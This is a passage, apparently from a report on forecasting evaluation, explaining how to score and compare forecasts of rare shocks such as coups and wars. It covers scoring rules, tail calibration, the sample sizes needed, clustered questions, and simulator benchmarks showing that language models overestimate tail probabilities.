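Paleka and colleagues do not propose a score that corrects for this, because the correction would depend on how each dataset's errors arise. In a test on shocks, few answers are recorded as yes, so a tester can at least check each of them by hand.

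### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists headlines celebrating economists who predicted the 2008 financial crisis. It also cites the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, and the scientists were not acquitted until 2015.

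Judging forecasters only on disasters rewards those who always predict one. Lerch and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose center varied. One forecaster knew the center each time, and another knew only the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist," knew the center but always added 2.5 times the overall standard deviation to it.

| Average log loss | All outcomes | Highest 5 percent only |
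|---|---|---|
| Knows the center | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Knows the long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. This reversal occurs when outcomes are hard to predict, as coups are. When the center almost completely determined the outcome, the well-informed forecaster won on the extreme cases too.

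Real data showed the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth from 1985 to mid-2011. In forecasts of the current quarter, a model with time-varying volatility had a better average log loss than a simpler model with constant volatility, 0.83 against 1.04. On roughly the weakest tenth of quarters, the simpler model appeared better, at 1.63 against 2.02.

For yes-or-no questions, the distortion can be calculated exactly. If a tester counts every coup *w* times and every quiet year once, and the true risk of a coup is *q*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*). With a true risk of 1 percent and coups counted ten times, that is 9.2 percent. If only the coups count, it is 100 percent. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that even sorting forecasts by outcome introduces a bias. Comparing the probabilities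 that several models gave to the 2023 coup in Gabon would therefore be a poor way to tell which model is best, even if none of them had seen the outcome.

A tester can focus on dangerous cases by selecting questions on anything known beforehand, such as a recent mutiny or a high base rate. Lerch and colleagues explain that selecting by the forecast is also valid for checking calibration. Events forecast at 10 percent should happen one time in ten, but there is no comparable standard for the forecasts made before coups that happened. A tester comparing two models should not select questions by the forecasts of just one of them. Keeping only the questions on which one model's forecast exceeded 5 percent would collect that model's overestimates and make the other model look better than it is.

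### Scores for whole distributions

Many shocks vary in size, so a forecaster can give a probability for every possible size instead of a single yes-or-no answer. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies the Brier score to the question "Will the outcome exceed this threshold?" at every threshold and adds up the results. Suppose two forecasters predict deaths in a conflict, and the toll turns out to be 3,000:

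| Chance that deaths exceed | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Sum of Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.543 |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.600 |

The first forecaster does better because she gave more probability to exceeding 1,000. The full CRPS uses all thresholds instead of three and is measured in the same unit as the outcome, here deaths. If a forecaster gives a single number with certainty, the score equals the absolute error. One very large war can dominate an average of scores measured in deaths, so a tester might score forecasts of the logarithm of the death toll instead.

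The log score also works for distributions, using the probability density at the observed value. It doesn't measure how close the rest of the forecast was to that value. If 3,000 people die, a forecaster who concentrated her probability near 2,900 gets credit only for her density at 3,000, whereas the CRPS also rewards her for being close.

Weighted versions of both scores emphasize large outcomes without rewarding constant alarm. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only thresholds above a chosen level, such as 1,000 deaths. The censored likelihood score, a weighted log score, uses the exact size of an outcome above that level; for any other outcome, it uses only the forecast probability of staying below the level. Both weighted scores remain proper because quiet years still count. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS again ranked the extremist last, at 0.575,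 but barely separated the well-informed forecaster, at 0.018, from the one who knew only the long-run distribution, at 0.019.

Lerch and colleagues tested how reliably each score identified the better of two forecasts and found little benefit from weighting. If one of the two is the true distribution, statistical theory favors the ordinary log score, because the most powerful test available is based on the difference in log scores. Weighting can even favor the worse forecast. When none of the outcomes exceeds the threshold, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecaster placed above it, and the forecaster who placed less scores better. With samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution prone to extremes, raising the threshold made the weighted scores more often choose the forecast that gave extremes too little probability.

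### Limits in the far tail

More data would solve the problem of empty samples, but it would not let scores reliably assess a forecast's tail, meaning the probabilities it gives to the most extreme outcomes. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that no proper score can reliably separate a true distribution from one with a very different tail. They mix a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. This worsens the expected score by at most a fixed number times λ/(1 − λ), so a small enough λ brings the score arbitrarily close to the best possible. Yet for any λ above zero, the mixed forecast overstates the chance of sufficiently large outcomes, by a factor that grows without limit as the outcomes get larger.

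The theorem concerns outcomes of ever greater size, so it doesn't rule out scoring a fixed question such as "Will a war kill more than a million people?" Brehmer and Strokorb also expect less trouble with measures such as a high quantile, like the death toll exceeded in only one year in a hundred. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) extends the warning to AI models that predict whole distributions from tables of data, cautioning that a small difference in expected scores need not mean similar tails.

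Using several scores at once doesn't remove the limit, according to Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. They propose checking the tail's calibration directly, in two parts. The first is how often extreme outcomes occur:

Occurrence ratio = share of outcomes above the threshold / average forecast probability of exceeding it

If forecasts for 500 country-years gave an average chance of 2 percent that deaths would exceed 1,000, the tester should see about ten such cases. Twenty would give a ratio of observed to expected cases of 2, a sign that the forecasts were too low. The second part checks the forecasts of severity. Among the cases above 1,000 deaths, about half the tolls should exceed the median predicted for such cases, about a tenth should exceed the predicted 90th percentile, and so on.

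Allen and colleagues show that a forecaster can pass one part and fail the other. Their "misinformed forecaster" predicts extremes at the right average rate but uses information unrelated to the actual cases, so she badly underestimates how severe the extremes are when they occur. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration, or the reverse. The method suits weather, and Allen and colleagues applied it to rainfall forecasts in Europe. A test on wars would have far fewer extreme cases with which to assess either part.

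### Do yes-or-no questions miss the point?

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, argues that forecasting tournaments measure the wrong thing. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes "binaries", which pay a fixed amount if an event happens, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss depends on the event's size. Most real exposures are vanilla.

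Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall, because a fall would be much larger. How often such a trader correctly predicts the market's direction would be a poor guide to whether the trader makes money.

His mathematical argument concerns fat-tailed quantities, in which a few huge cases account for much of the total. He counts war casualties and market crashes among them. If the chance of exceeding a large size *K* falls in proportion to *K*^−α, with α above 1, then

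Expected loss from events larger than *K* ≈ *K* · P(loss > *K*) · α / (α − 1)

For thin-tailed quantities such as human height, the last factor is close to 1, so the probability of crossing a high threshold nearly determines the expected loss. For fat-tailed quantities, that factor can be large. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1 percent chance to a war with more than 100,000 deaths. One believes that α is 2 and expects 2,000 deaths a year from such wars, while the other believes that α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses in an illustration, and expects about 7,700. They would get identical scores on the yes-or-no question despite an almost fourfold difference in the deaths they expect. Taleb concludes that under fat tails there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster" on which to base a yes-or-no question.

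Taleb and Tetlock later disagreed about what this implies. When Taleb and others called the superforecasting program a masquerade in 2022, Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments were meant to improve analysts' answers to questions that resolve soon, some of which can serve as early warnings of larger dangers. They said the tournaments were never meant to estimate the tails of distributions.

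They also argue that the two programs serve different purposes. Forecasting skill determines how many false alarms a government must accept to catch a given share of real threats, while precaution is a choice about how many to accept. In their illustration, loosely based on tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise false alarms in 16 percent of harmless cases, compared with 31 percent for ordinary forecasters. Catching 99 percent of the threats raises those rates to 90 and 96 percent. The illustration supports their point that skill helps at every level of caution, but it also shows that skill helps little when a government must catch nearly every threat.

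The two sides disagree less about measurement than their language suggests. Tetlock and colleagues accept that estimating the risk of a war with millions of deaths would require different metrics. They suggest asking for whole probability distributions and using proper scores suited to the decision, such as the log score, which heavily penalizes errors in tiny probabilities.

How much information a yes-or-no question loses depends on the kind of shock. A coup either succeeds or fails, although its consequences vary. Wars and market crashes vary in size, so they need questions at several thresholds, which a language model can answer as easily as a single question. The two forecasters who agreed on 1 percent for 100,000 deaths would then give different probabilities for a million deaths, about 0.01 percent and 0.07 percent. The extra question reveals their disagreement, but a tester could wait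 thousands of years for an outcome that helps settle it.

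## How many questions a fair comparison needs

If two models answer the same coup questions, one will almost always have a better average score. Before running the test, a tester can calculate how many questions are needed to tell a real difference from luck.

### Deriving the number

Let *d* be one forecaster's loss minus the other's on a given question. Across questions, *d* has a true average of δ and a standard deviation of σ. The average observed over *n* independent questions typically differs from δ by about σ/√*n*, the standard error.

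Testers usually accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference between two equally good forecasters. They therefore require an observed average at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also usually want 80 percent statistical power, meaning that a real difference of size δ should pass this threshold four times in five. That happens if δ lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

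δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ/√*n*, so *n* = 7.85 · σ²/δ²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for tests of language models, with extra terms for the randomness in a model's answers. In one of the paper's examples, detecting a gap of three percentage points takes about 969 questions.

Now suppose every country has a true coup risk *q*. One forecaster reports *q* and a rival always reports *r*. For the Brier score, δ is (*r* − *q*)² and σ is 2|*r* − *q*|√(*q*(1 − *q*)), which gives

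*n* = 7.85 · 4*q*(1 − *q*) / (*r* − *q*)²

For the log score, δ is the excess score, and σ is √(*q*(1 − *q*)) times the difference between log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) and log(*r*/(1 − *r*)). With a true risk of 2 percent and natural logarithms, the results are:

| Rival always says | Score | δ | σ | Questions needed | Expected coups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Brier | 0.0009 | 0.0084 | 684 | 14 |
| 5% | Log | 0.0121 | 0.133 | 936 | 19 |
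| 0.5% | Brier | 0.000225 | 0.0042 | 2,735 | 55 |
| 0.5% | Log | 0.0128 | 0.196 | 1,833 | 37 |

A test that covers 200 countries produces 200 answers a year, so 684 questions take about three and a half years and 2,735 take nearly fourteen.

When one forecaster always says 2 percent, the true rate, and a rival always says 5 percent, the tester needs fewer questions with the Brier score than with the log score. The log score requires fewer if the rival always says 0.5 percent. Because each forecaster repeats one number, which of them scores better depends only on the share of countries that have coups, and they tie at some break-even share. The farther that share is from the true 2 percent, the fewer questions the tester needs. It is halfway between the two forecasts under the Brier score and closer to the lower forecast under the log score. Against the 5 percent rival, the break-even share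 is 3.5 percent under the Brier score and 3.28 percent under the log score. Against the 0.5 percent rival, the shares are 1.25 and 1.08 percent.

The number of shocks matters more than the number of questions. If the rival always overstates the risk by a factor of two and a half, a tester using the Brier score needs 126 questions when the true risk is 10 percent, 684 when it is 2 percent and about 7,000 when it is 0.2 percent. Each of these tests would contain 13 or 14 shocks on average.

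A foreign ministry would care more about whether a model can pick out the dangerous countries. Suppose a fifth of countries have a coup risk of 8 percent and the rest have a risk of 0.5 percent, which again averages 2 percent. One model forecasts each country's true risk, and the other forecasts 2 percent for all of them. To tell the models apart, the tester needs about 2,100 questions under the Brier score or 1,050 under the log score, or roughly five to ten years of forecasts for 200 countries. These figures assume an exceptionally good model, which can identify the fifth of countries where four in five coups will happen.

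### Why both forecasters should answer the same questions

If the forecasters who say 2 and 5 percent answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 329,000 questions under the Brier score instead of 684. A few extra coups in one set would outweigh the difference between the forecasters' scores. When both answer the same questions, every coup affects both scores, so most of its effect cancels out when the scores are compared.

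*AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who is always 1 percent closer to the outcome than a rival. This advantage would be hard to detect from separate confidence intervals around the two average scores, but the question-by-question differences would show it.

Pairing helps most when forecasters make similar errors, as current models do. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six models on resolved Polymarket questions. On questions from after the models' cutoffs, the squared errors of the four Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75. If two models' squared errors have that correlation and equal variance, pairing cuts the variance of the difference to a quarter of what it would be without pairing, so the comparison needs only a quarter as many questions.

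On 1,501 questions, Li, Li and Cong found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.001 to 0.017. Liptay and colleagues detected an improvement of the same size between two Gemini versions on their 1,417 questions. But only 34 of the Polymarket questions from after the cutoffs concerned geopolitics, so a significant result for the whole set is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts wars or coups.

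### When there are too few shocks for the formula

The formula assumes that the average of *d* follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the questions include only about 14 coups. If the true risk were 3.5 percent, forecasts of 2 and 5 percent would be equally good under the Brier score. Yet on 684 questions, the 2 percent forecaster would come out significantly better on the usual test about 5.4 percent of the time, instead of the intended 2.5 percent. A test using exact probabilities would give that result only with 14 or fewer coups, while the usual test allows up to 16. If the true risk is 2 percent, the stricter cutoff lowers the power from 78 to 60 percent, and raising it to 80 percent takes a little over 1,000 questions.

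Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found similar errors in simulated tests of model accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing questions from the test, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Miller considers the bell-curve formula adequate for large tests, and Bowyer and colleagues agree for tests with thousands of questions. However, a test on coups can have many hundreds of questions and still have too few where a coup happened.

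The formula fails if no coup occurs, which happens in 13 percent of 100-question tests when the true risk is 2 percent. If both forecasts are constant, *d* is then the same on every question, so its measured spread is zero and the result implies complete certainty that the lower forecast is better. Redrawing the questions doesn't help, because every redrawn set also contains no coups.

A tester can still calculate which risks are compatible with a quiet record. If the risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no event in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

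*p* = 3/*n*

This "rule of three" gives the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval and works well for more than about 30 cases. Fifty country-years without a coup are compatible with any coup risk up to about 6 percent, so they can't rule out a risk of 2 or 5 percent. Ruling out 2 percent takes 150 country-years without a coup, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes 3,000.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not show a drug is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. Testers need the same caution because obscure coup attempts can go unrecorded.

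### When one war settles dozens of questions

All these numbers are for independent questions. But a single war can determine whether deaths pass 1,000, whether the currency collapses, whether the government defaults and whether a neighbor closes its border. A model that predicted the war will probably do well on all of these questions, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

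Suppose a test has clusters of *m* related questions, and ρ is the correlation between the values of *d* for any two questions in a cluster. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of *m* variances, each σ², and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing this by *m*σ², the variance for independent questions, gives the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For clusters of 20 questions with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, the design effect is 4.8, so the number of questions needed rises from 684 to about 3,280, or from 2,735 to about 13,130. Adding more questions about the same war would hardly help, because 20 such questions provide about as much information as 4.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would provide only as much as five.

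If the forecasts are constant and the true risk is 2 percent, a correlation of 0.2 means that one yes answer raises the chance of a yes on each other question in the cluster to about 22 percent. That increase is plausible for questions about one war but would be extraordinary for coups across 20 countries. If one coup only doubled the risk in the other 19 countries, the correlation would be about 0.02 and the design effect 1.4.

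*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, emphasizes that even a small correlation matters in a large cluster. If a global recession linked all 200 countries in a given year with a correlation of 0.02, the design effect would be about 5. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for clusters tripled the standard error, which implies that the test would need nine times as many questions.

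Many published confidence intervals do not account for questions that depend on the same event. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) resamples its 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions one at a time, and Li, Li and Cong resample individual markets. If several of those questions share an event, the intervals are probably too narrow.

To correct for this, the tester redraws whole crises or periods. The tester assigns every question to a group, such as West Africa in the first half of 2026, before knowing the outcomes. If there are 40 groups, the tester draws 40 at random, allowing repeats, and averages *d* over all the questions in them. The tester repeats this 10,000 times, and the interval spans the middle 95 percent of the averages. The method assumes that groups are independent, so two neighboring regions affected by the same war belong in one group.

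This method also needs enough groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 math problems from a larger pool. Some sets used 100 different templates, while others used ten variants of each of ten templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the score for the whole pool only 51 percent of the time. Computing the intervals by redrawing whole templates raised this to 85 percent. In a similar test on programming tasks from only two software projects, intervals computed by redrawing whole projects were right 53 percent of the time.

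Qiu got much better intervals by estimating the correlation within groups from earlier data and widening the ordinary intervals to match. For simple accuracy, the widened intervals contained the true value 93 to 98 percent of the time. A tester with only three wars could use a correlation from past forecasting contests, but three wars would be too few to confirm that it still applied.

Redrawing by period has the same weakness. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) measured how well a system's monthly rankings matched later results over 36 months. The interval for the average correlation ran from −0.023 to 0.282 when months were treated as independent, and from 0.039 to 0.228, which excludes zero, when they were grouped into six-month blocks. The researchers found a slight tendency for good and bad months to alternate, which can narrow an interval, but they remained cautious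 because they had only 36 months, enough for just six separate blocks.

### Betting everything on one scenario

When many questions depend on one hidden event, a reckless forecaster can beat an honest one. Paleka and colleagues show this with a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, every question in the test has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes, and if it lands tails, every question has a one-third chance. Nobody sees the coin before forecasting, so the honest probability is 50 percent for each question. The expected log scores per question, where closer to zero is better, are:

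| Forecast on every question | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (bets on heads) | −0.637 | −0.868 | −0.752 |
| 1/3 (bets on tails) | −0.868 | −0.637 | −0.752 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but will almost always finish second in a test with many questions. Adding questions makes this more certain, because all the questions depend on the same coin.

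Paleka and colleagues describe a system asked in September 2024 about US politics in 2025. An honest system would estimate each answer under both possible results of the November presidential election and weight the estimates by the probability of each result. A system that assumed one candidate would win could score very well or very badly on the whole set of questions. In a set about geopolitical shocks, the unknown event might be a war in the Persian Gulf that affects oil prices, shipping and several governments' finances. If the war has a 10 percent chance, a system that treats it as certain will score exceptionally well in one test out of ten.

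*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains that a prize for first place encourages such bets. They can also arise unintentionally, because one system may happen to lean toward whichever scenario comes true if developers enter many systems with different biases.

Paleka and colleagues propose testing on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date. Changing only the resolution dates isn't enough, because forecasts made in September 2024 about 2025 and 2026 would both depend on the same election. In the coin example, a forecaster who always bets on heads has a 50 percent chance of beating the honest one over one period. Over ten periods with a new coin each time, the bettor's average is better only if at least eight coins land heads, which has a 5.5 percent chance.

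### The luckiest of many systems

The top system's score on a leaderboard is likely to overstate its skill, even if every system forecasts honestly and the questions are independent. Systems reach the top partly through skill and partly through luck on those questions. If 200 systems were equally skilled and their errors were independent, the top scorer would appear about 2.7 standard errors better than it really is. If their errors were correlated at 0.75, as among the Claude models, it would appear about 1.4 standard errors better.

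Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much luck inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, using results from 173 systems. They repeatedly drew about 270 tasks at random, ranked the systems on those tasks, and compared the winner's score with its score on all 500. They then scaled the average excess to the size of the full test. The two leaders tied at 79.2 percent, and the researchers estimate that 0.9 points of this was luck. Another 11 systems were too close to the leaders to separate from them. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

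In a test on 14 benchmarks that ranked systems on half the tasks and scored them again on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method assumes independent tasks, so a test on shocks would have to resample whole crises here too. In a year with four coups, the leader may be the system that happened to give those four countries the highest probabilities.

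Testing many systems also produces false discoveries. If a tester compares 200 systems with an equally good benchmark, about five will appear significantly better by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every pair of models, including pairs the user might not have planned to report. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of comparisons. For 200 comparisons, the tester needs about 2.6 times as many questions for the same power, which raises the requirement from 684 to about 1,770. Alternatively, the tester can choose the best system using one set of events and measure how good it is on a later set.

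### Raising power honestly

Apart from pairing, the best way to improve a comparison is to add unrelated cases. Twenty questions about each of 50 crises provide far more information than 100 questions about each of ten. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from only two projects, scores varied so much that the 40 tasks were only as informative as about 26 drawn at random. Drawing them evenly from eight projects made scores vary slightly less than random choice did. Tests on shocks should also cover many regions and years, including quiet ones.

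Asking a model the same question several times and averaging its forecasts removes some of the randomness in its answers. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The gain would be smaller for coups, because most of the randomness comes from whether a coup happens, and each country has only one outcome per year.

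A tester can also pool evidence through a prior, a starting estimate that new data adjust. Suppose the tester estimates a 2 percent annual coup risk from earlier records and gives that estimate the weight of 100 country-years with two coups. After 50 country-years without a coup in one region, the estimate for that region falls to 2/150, or 1.3 percent. With three coups in those 50 country-years, it would rise to 5/150, or 3.3 percent. The tester can combine small samples of coups, defaults and wars in the same way by assuming that a model's advantage on one kind of shock resembles its advantage on the others.

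The result then depends partly on that assumption. Bowyer and colleagues recommend such Bayesian methods for small tests but use priors that favor no particular result, because informative priors can be arbitrary. Basing the prior on a model's success with ordinary questions would be especially misleading here, because testers would be assuming that its skill carries over to rare shocks, which is what they need to find out. They should therefore report how the result changes under a more skeptical prior.

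Registering the test in advance keeps the stated error rate accurate, though it doesn't add information. The plan should fix the questions, the groups, the score, the main comparison and the end date. A tester who checks for significance after each of five equal batches of questions, and stops at the first significant result, will report a false difference about 14 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

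### Events that happen once a decade

If an event happens in a tenth of country-years, 200 countries will supply about 20 cases a year. If it happens once a decade in the whole world, as a global financial crisis might, adding countries doesn't help, because the tester still gets only one answer a year.

If the true risk of such a crisis is 10 percent a year, it would take about 18 years under the Brier score to distinguish an accurate forecaster from one who always says 50 percent, and 126 years to distinguish her from one who always says 25 percent. Distinguishing her from one who always says 2.5 percent would take about 500 years under the Brier score and 340 under the log score. These figures assume that the risk never changes, which is implausible over centuries.

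If an event has never happened, the rule of three estimates the upper limit on its annual risk, at 95 percent confidence, as three divided by the number of years observed. The 81 years without a nuclear attack are therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 3.7 percent a year, or 31 percent over a decade, if the annual risk was constant and the years independent. This record is evidence against a forecaster who has said 10 percent every year, but it can't show whether 1 percent or 0.1 percent is closer to the truth.

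Small differences between good models are also impractical to detect, even for coups. Under the Brier score, distinguishing a correct forecast of 2 percent from a constant forecast of 2.5 percent would take about 24,600 independent questions, or 123 years of annual forecasts for 200 countries.

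## Tests in simulated worlds and tests of consistency

Because real coups are so rare, testers also need evidence that doesn't depend on them. They can use a simulated world, which a computer can replay until even rare events have happened often enough to count. They can also check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other under the rules of probability, and they can do this on the day the model gives them.

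### Replaying a world

IARPA, which sponsored the human forecasting tournaments, used simulations to study a related problem, counterfactual forecasts, in its FOCUS program. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* defines these as statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. Analysts make such a statement when they conclude that better methods would have prevented an intelligence failure, but nobody can rerun the events to check. According to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, the program therefore had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Lee and colleagues describe the 2017 proposal, in which forecasters would read reports on games of Civilization that the computer had played.

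ForecastBench-Sim, by Lee and colleagues, applies the idea to language models. Most of the team is at the Forecasting Research Institute, which created ForecastBench. The November 2026 version of ForecastBench-Sim has three simulators. The main one for rare events is Micropolis, the open-source release of the 1989 game SimCity, in which floods, plane crashes and other disasters strike a growing city.

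The researchers load one of 15 cities, let it run without a mayor until game year 20 or 30, and save its complete state as a snapshot. They produce a text report of the city's current and past population, traffic, crime and pollution, and its disasters so far. The model sees only this report and 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a nuclear meltdown will occur. It answers each for periods of 3, 5, 7 and 10 game years.

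To estimate the true probabilities, the computer restores the snapshot 1,000 times and runs it forward with different random numbers each time. If a meltdown occurs in 15 of the 1,000 replays, its estimated probability is 1.5 percent. The researchers compare the model's forecast with that figure rather than with a single outcome. They use the excess score, which is the forecast's expected loss minus the expected loss of the true probability. For tail questions they use the log version of this score, measured in bits.

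This removes most of the luck that makes real tests slow, and 1,000 replays of one city take less than two minutes. For an event with a true probability of 1.5 percent, the estimate from 1,000 replays will usually fall within about 0.8 percentage points of that figure. An event that never occurs in 1,000 replays could still have a probability of up to 0.3 percent, by the rule of three. A tester can always get more precision by running more replays. At the speed the researchers report, a million replays of one snapshot would take a single processor core about 30 hours, and an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would occur in about ten of them.

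However, all the questions about one city share its layout and history, so the 15 cities form only 15 clusters, no matter how many times the computer replays them.

### Selecting rare events by their probability

Lee and colleagues select questions by how often the event occurs across replays, not by a single outcome. This avoids the forecaster's dilemma, in which always predicting disaster earns the best score. A tail question is one whose event occurs in at least one replay but in no more than 5 percent of them. If a meltdown occurs in 20 of 1,000 replays, the test includes the question along with the 980 replays that had no meltdown. A forecaster who answered 90 percent would have an excess score of about 3.1 bits on that question, far worse than any model's average.

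Of the 3,000 questions about cities, 940 met this definition. The event never occurred in another 826, which the researchers left out of the tail set because a count of zero does not show how small the probability is.

The second simulator with tail questions is FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game similar to Civilization. In each of eight games, five computer-played civilizations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60 and replayed it 1,000 times up to turn 210. The 300 tail questions cover events such as one civilization capturing a city from another or splitting in a civil war.

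### Forecasts that were too high

The same 24 models answered both sets.

| | City simulator | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Tail questions | 940 | 300 |
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Models' average forecasts | 5–30% | 13–34% |
| Excess score in bits, best and worst model | 0.048 and 0.599 | 0.151 and 0.704 |
| Excess score of the base rate | 0.124 | 0.268 |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 | 9 |
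| Excess score of always answering 5% | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Models that beat always answering 5% | 0 | 0 |

The base rate here is the average probability for the same kind of question, over the same period, in the other cities or games. If an event has a true probability of 1.5 percent, a forecast of 10 percent has an excess score of about 0.087 bits, and a forecast of 30 percent has an excess score of about 0.42 bits.

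In the city simulator, more capable models overestimated less. The rank correlation between tail scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks, was 0.75. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best.

In the strategy game, that correlation was only 0.34, with a 95 percent interval that includes zero. A good tail score there is poor evidence of judgment, because the nine models that beat the base rate were the ones that gave low probabilities to everything. A model could score well on real coup questions in the same way, by always answering "no". Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on tail questions but 22nd on questions with true probabilities between 5 and 95 percent. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, ranked second on tail questions and 23rd on the others.

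The results also varied by subject. On the 20 tail questions about civil wars, the game's closest equivalent to a domestic political shock, the models' average excess score was 0.057 bits, the lowest of any type. The average was about 0.39 bits for questions about whether a civilization would be eliminated, 0.40 for whether two would be at war on a given turn, and 0.62 for whether one would have a particular form of government. Twenty questions from eight games are too few to show that models judge civil wars well, but the spread gives some reason to doubt that forecasting rare events is a single skill.

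People already ask models for probabilities of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which leading models estimate the chances of catastrophic events. If those models turned risks of 1 or 2 percent into 10 percent, as many did in the city simulator, the dashboard would badly mislead its readers.

### How much of the overestimate is a real error?

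Selecting questions by their true probability can make even the best possible forecaster seem biased. Suppose 100 cities look identical in the report, but something it omits gives 90 of them a 1 percent risk of meltdown and the other ten a 31 percent risk. The average risk is 4 percent, so the best possible forecast from the report is 4 percent for every city. If a tester keeps only the cities with a true risk of 5 percent or less, that forecast will be four times the true risk.

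The reports omit some information. Those on the strategy game contain no map, but the replays start from the complete saved state. Lee and colleagues therefore treat an excess score of zero as a reference point that someone with only the report may be unable to reach.

In the strategy game, this effect could account for most of the apparent bias. The base rate is about right on average across all the questions the researchers generated, but on the tail set it averages 17 percent, close to the models' average forecast of 21 percent and far above the true average of 2 percent. On questions with true probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, the models' forecasts were too low, averaging 31 percent against a true average of 50 percent, so the models were not alarmist in general. Their forecasts hardly followed the true probabilities, with a correlation of 0.19, so they overestimated low probabilities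 and underestimated high ones.

It is also unfair to compare the models with a forecaster who always answers 5 percent, because that forecaster benefits from knowing that every question in the tail set has a probability of 5 percent or less. A forecaster who gave every city question the average probability of all 3,000 would have an excess score of 0.214 bits on the tail set, and 20 of the 24 models did better than that. But a model forecasting coups has a similar advantage, because it can look up or remember how rare they are, so it might overestimate coups less than meltdowns in an imaginary city.

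### How the prompt changes the bias

Part of the overestimate in the city simulator is certainly the models' own, because it changes with the prompt when the questions stay the same. Lee and colleagues had eight models answer questions about five cities, with different numbers of questions in each prompt:

| Questions per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess score on tail questions (bits) | 0.241 | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.134 |

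Forecasts for tail events were 15.1 percentage points too high on average when each prompt contained one question, and 7.2 points too high when it contained 50, the setting used for the main results. Missing information and the selection of questions cannot explain the difference, since both were the same each time. The correlation between forecasts and true probabilities stayed between 0.60 and 0.65, so the models told riskier questions from safer ones about equally well in every format, even though the general level of their forecasts changed.

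One cause may be the example in the prompt, which gave two sample probabilities, 0.65 and 0.03, to show the answer format. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5 percent of the questions it received singly, but to only 1.9 percent of those in pairs. When the researchers dropped every answer of 0.65, the excess score for single questions fell from 0.241 to 0.208 bits, so copying the example might explain some of the effect but not all. A model given many questions together may also take into account that the events can't all be likely, though the experiment didn't test this.

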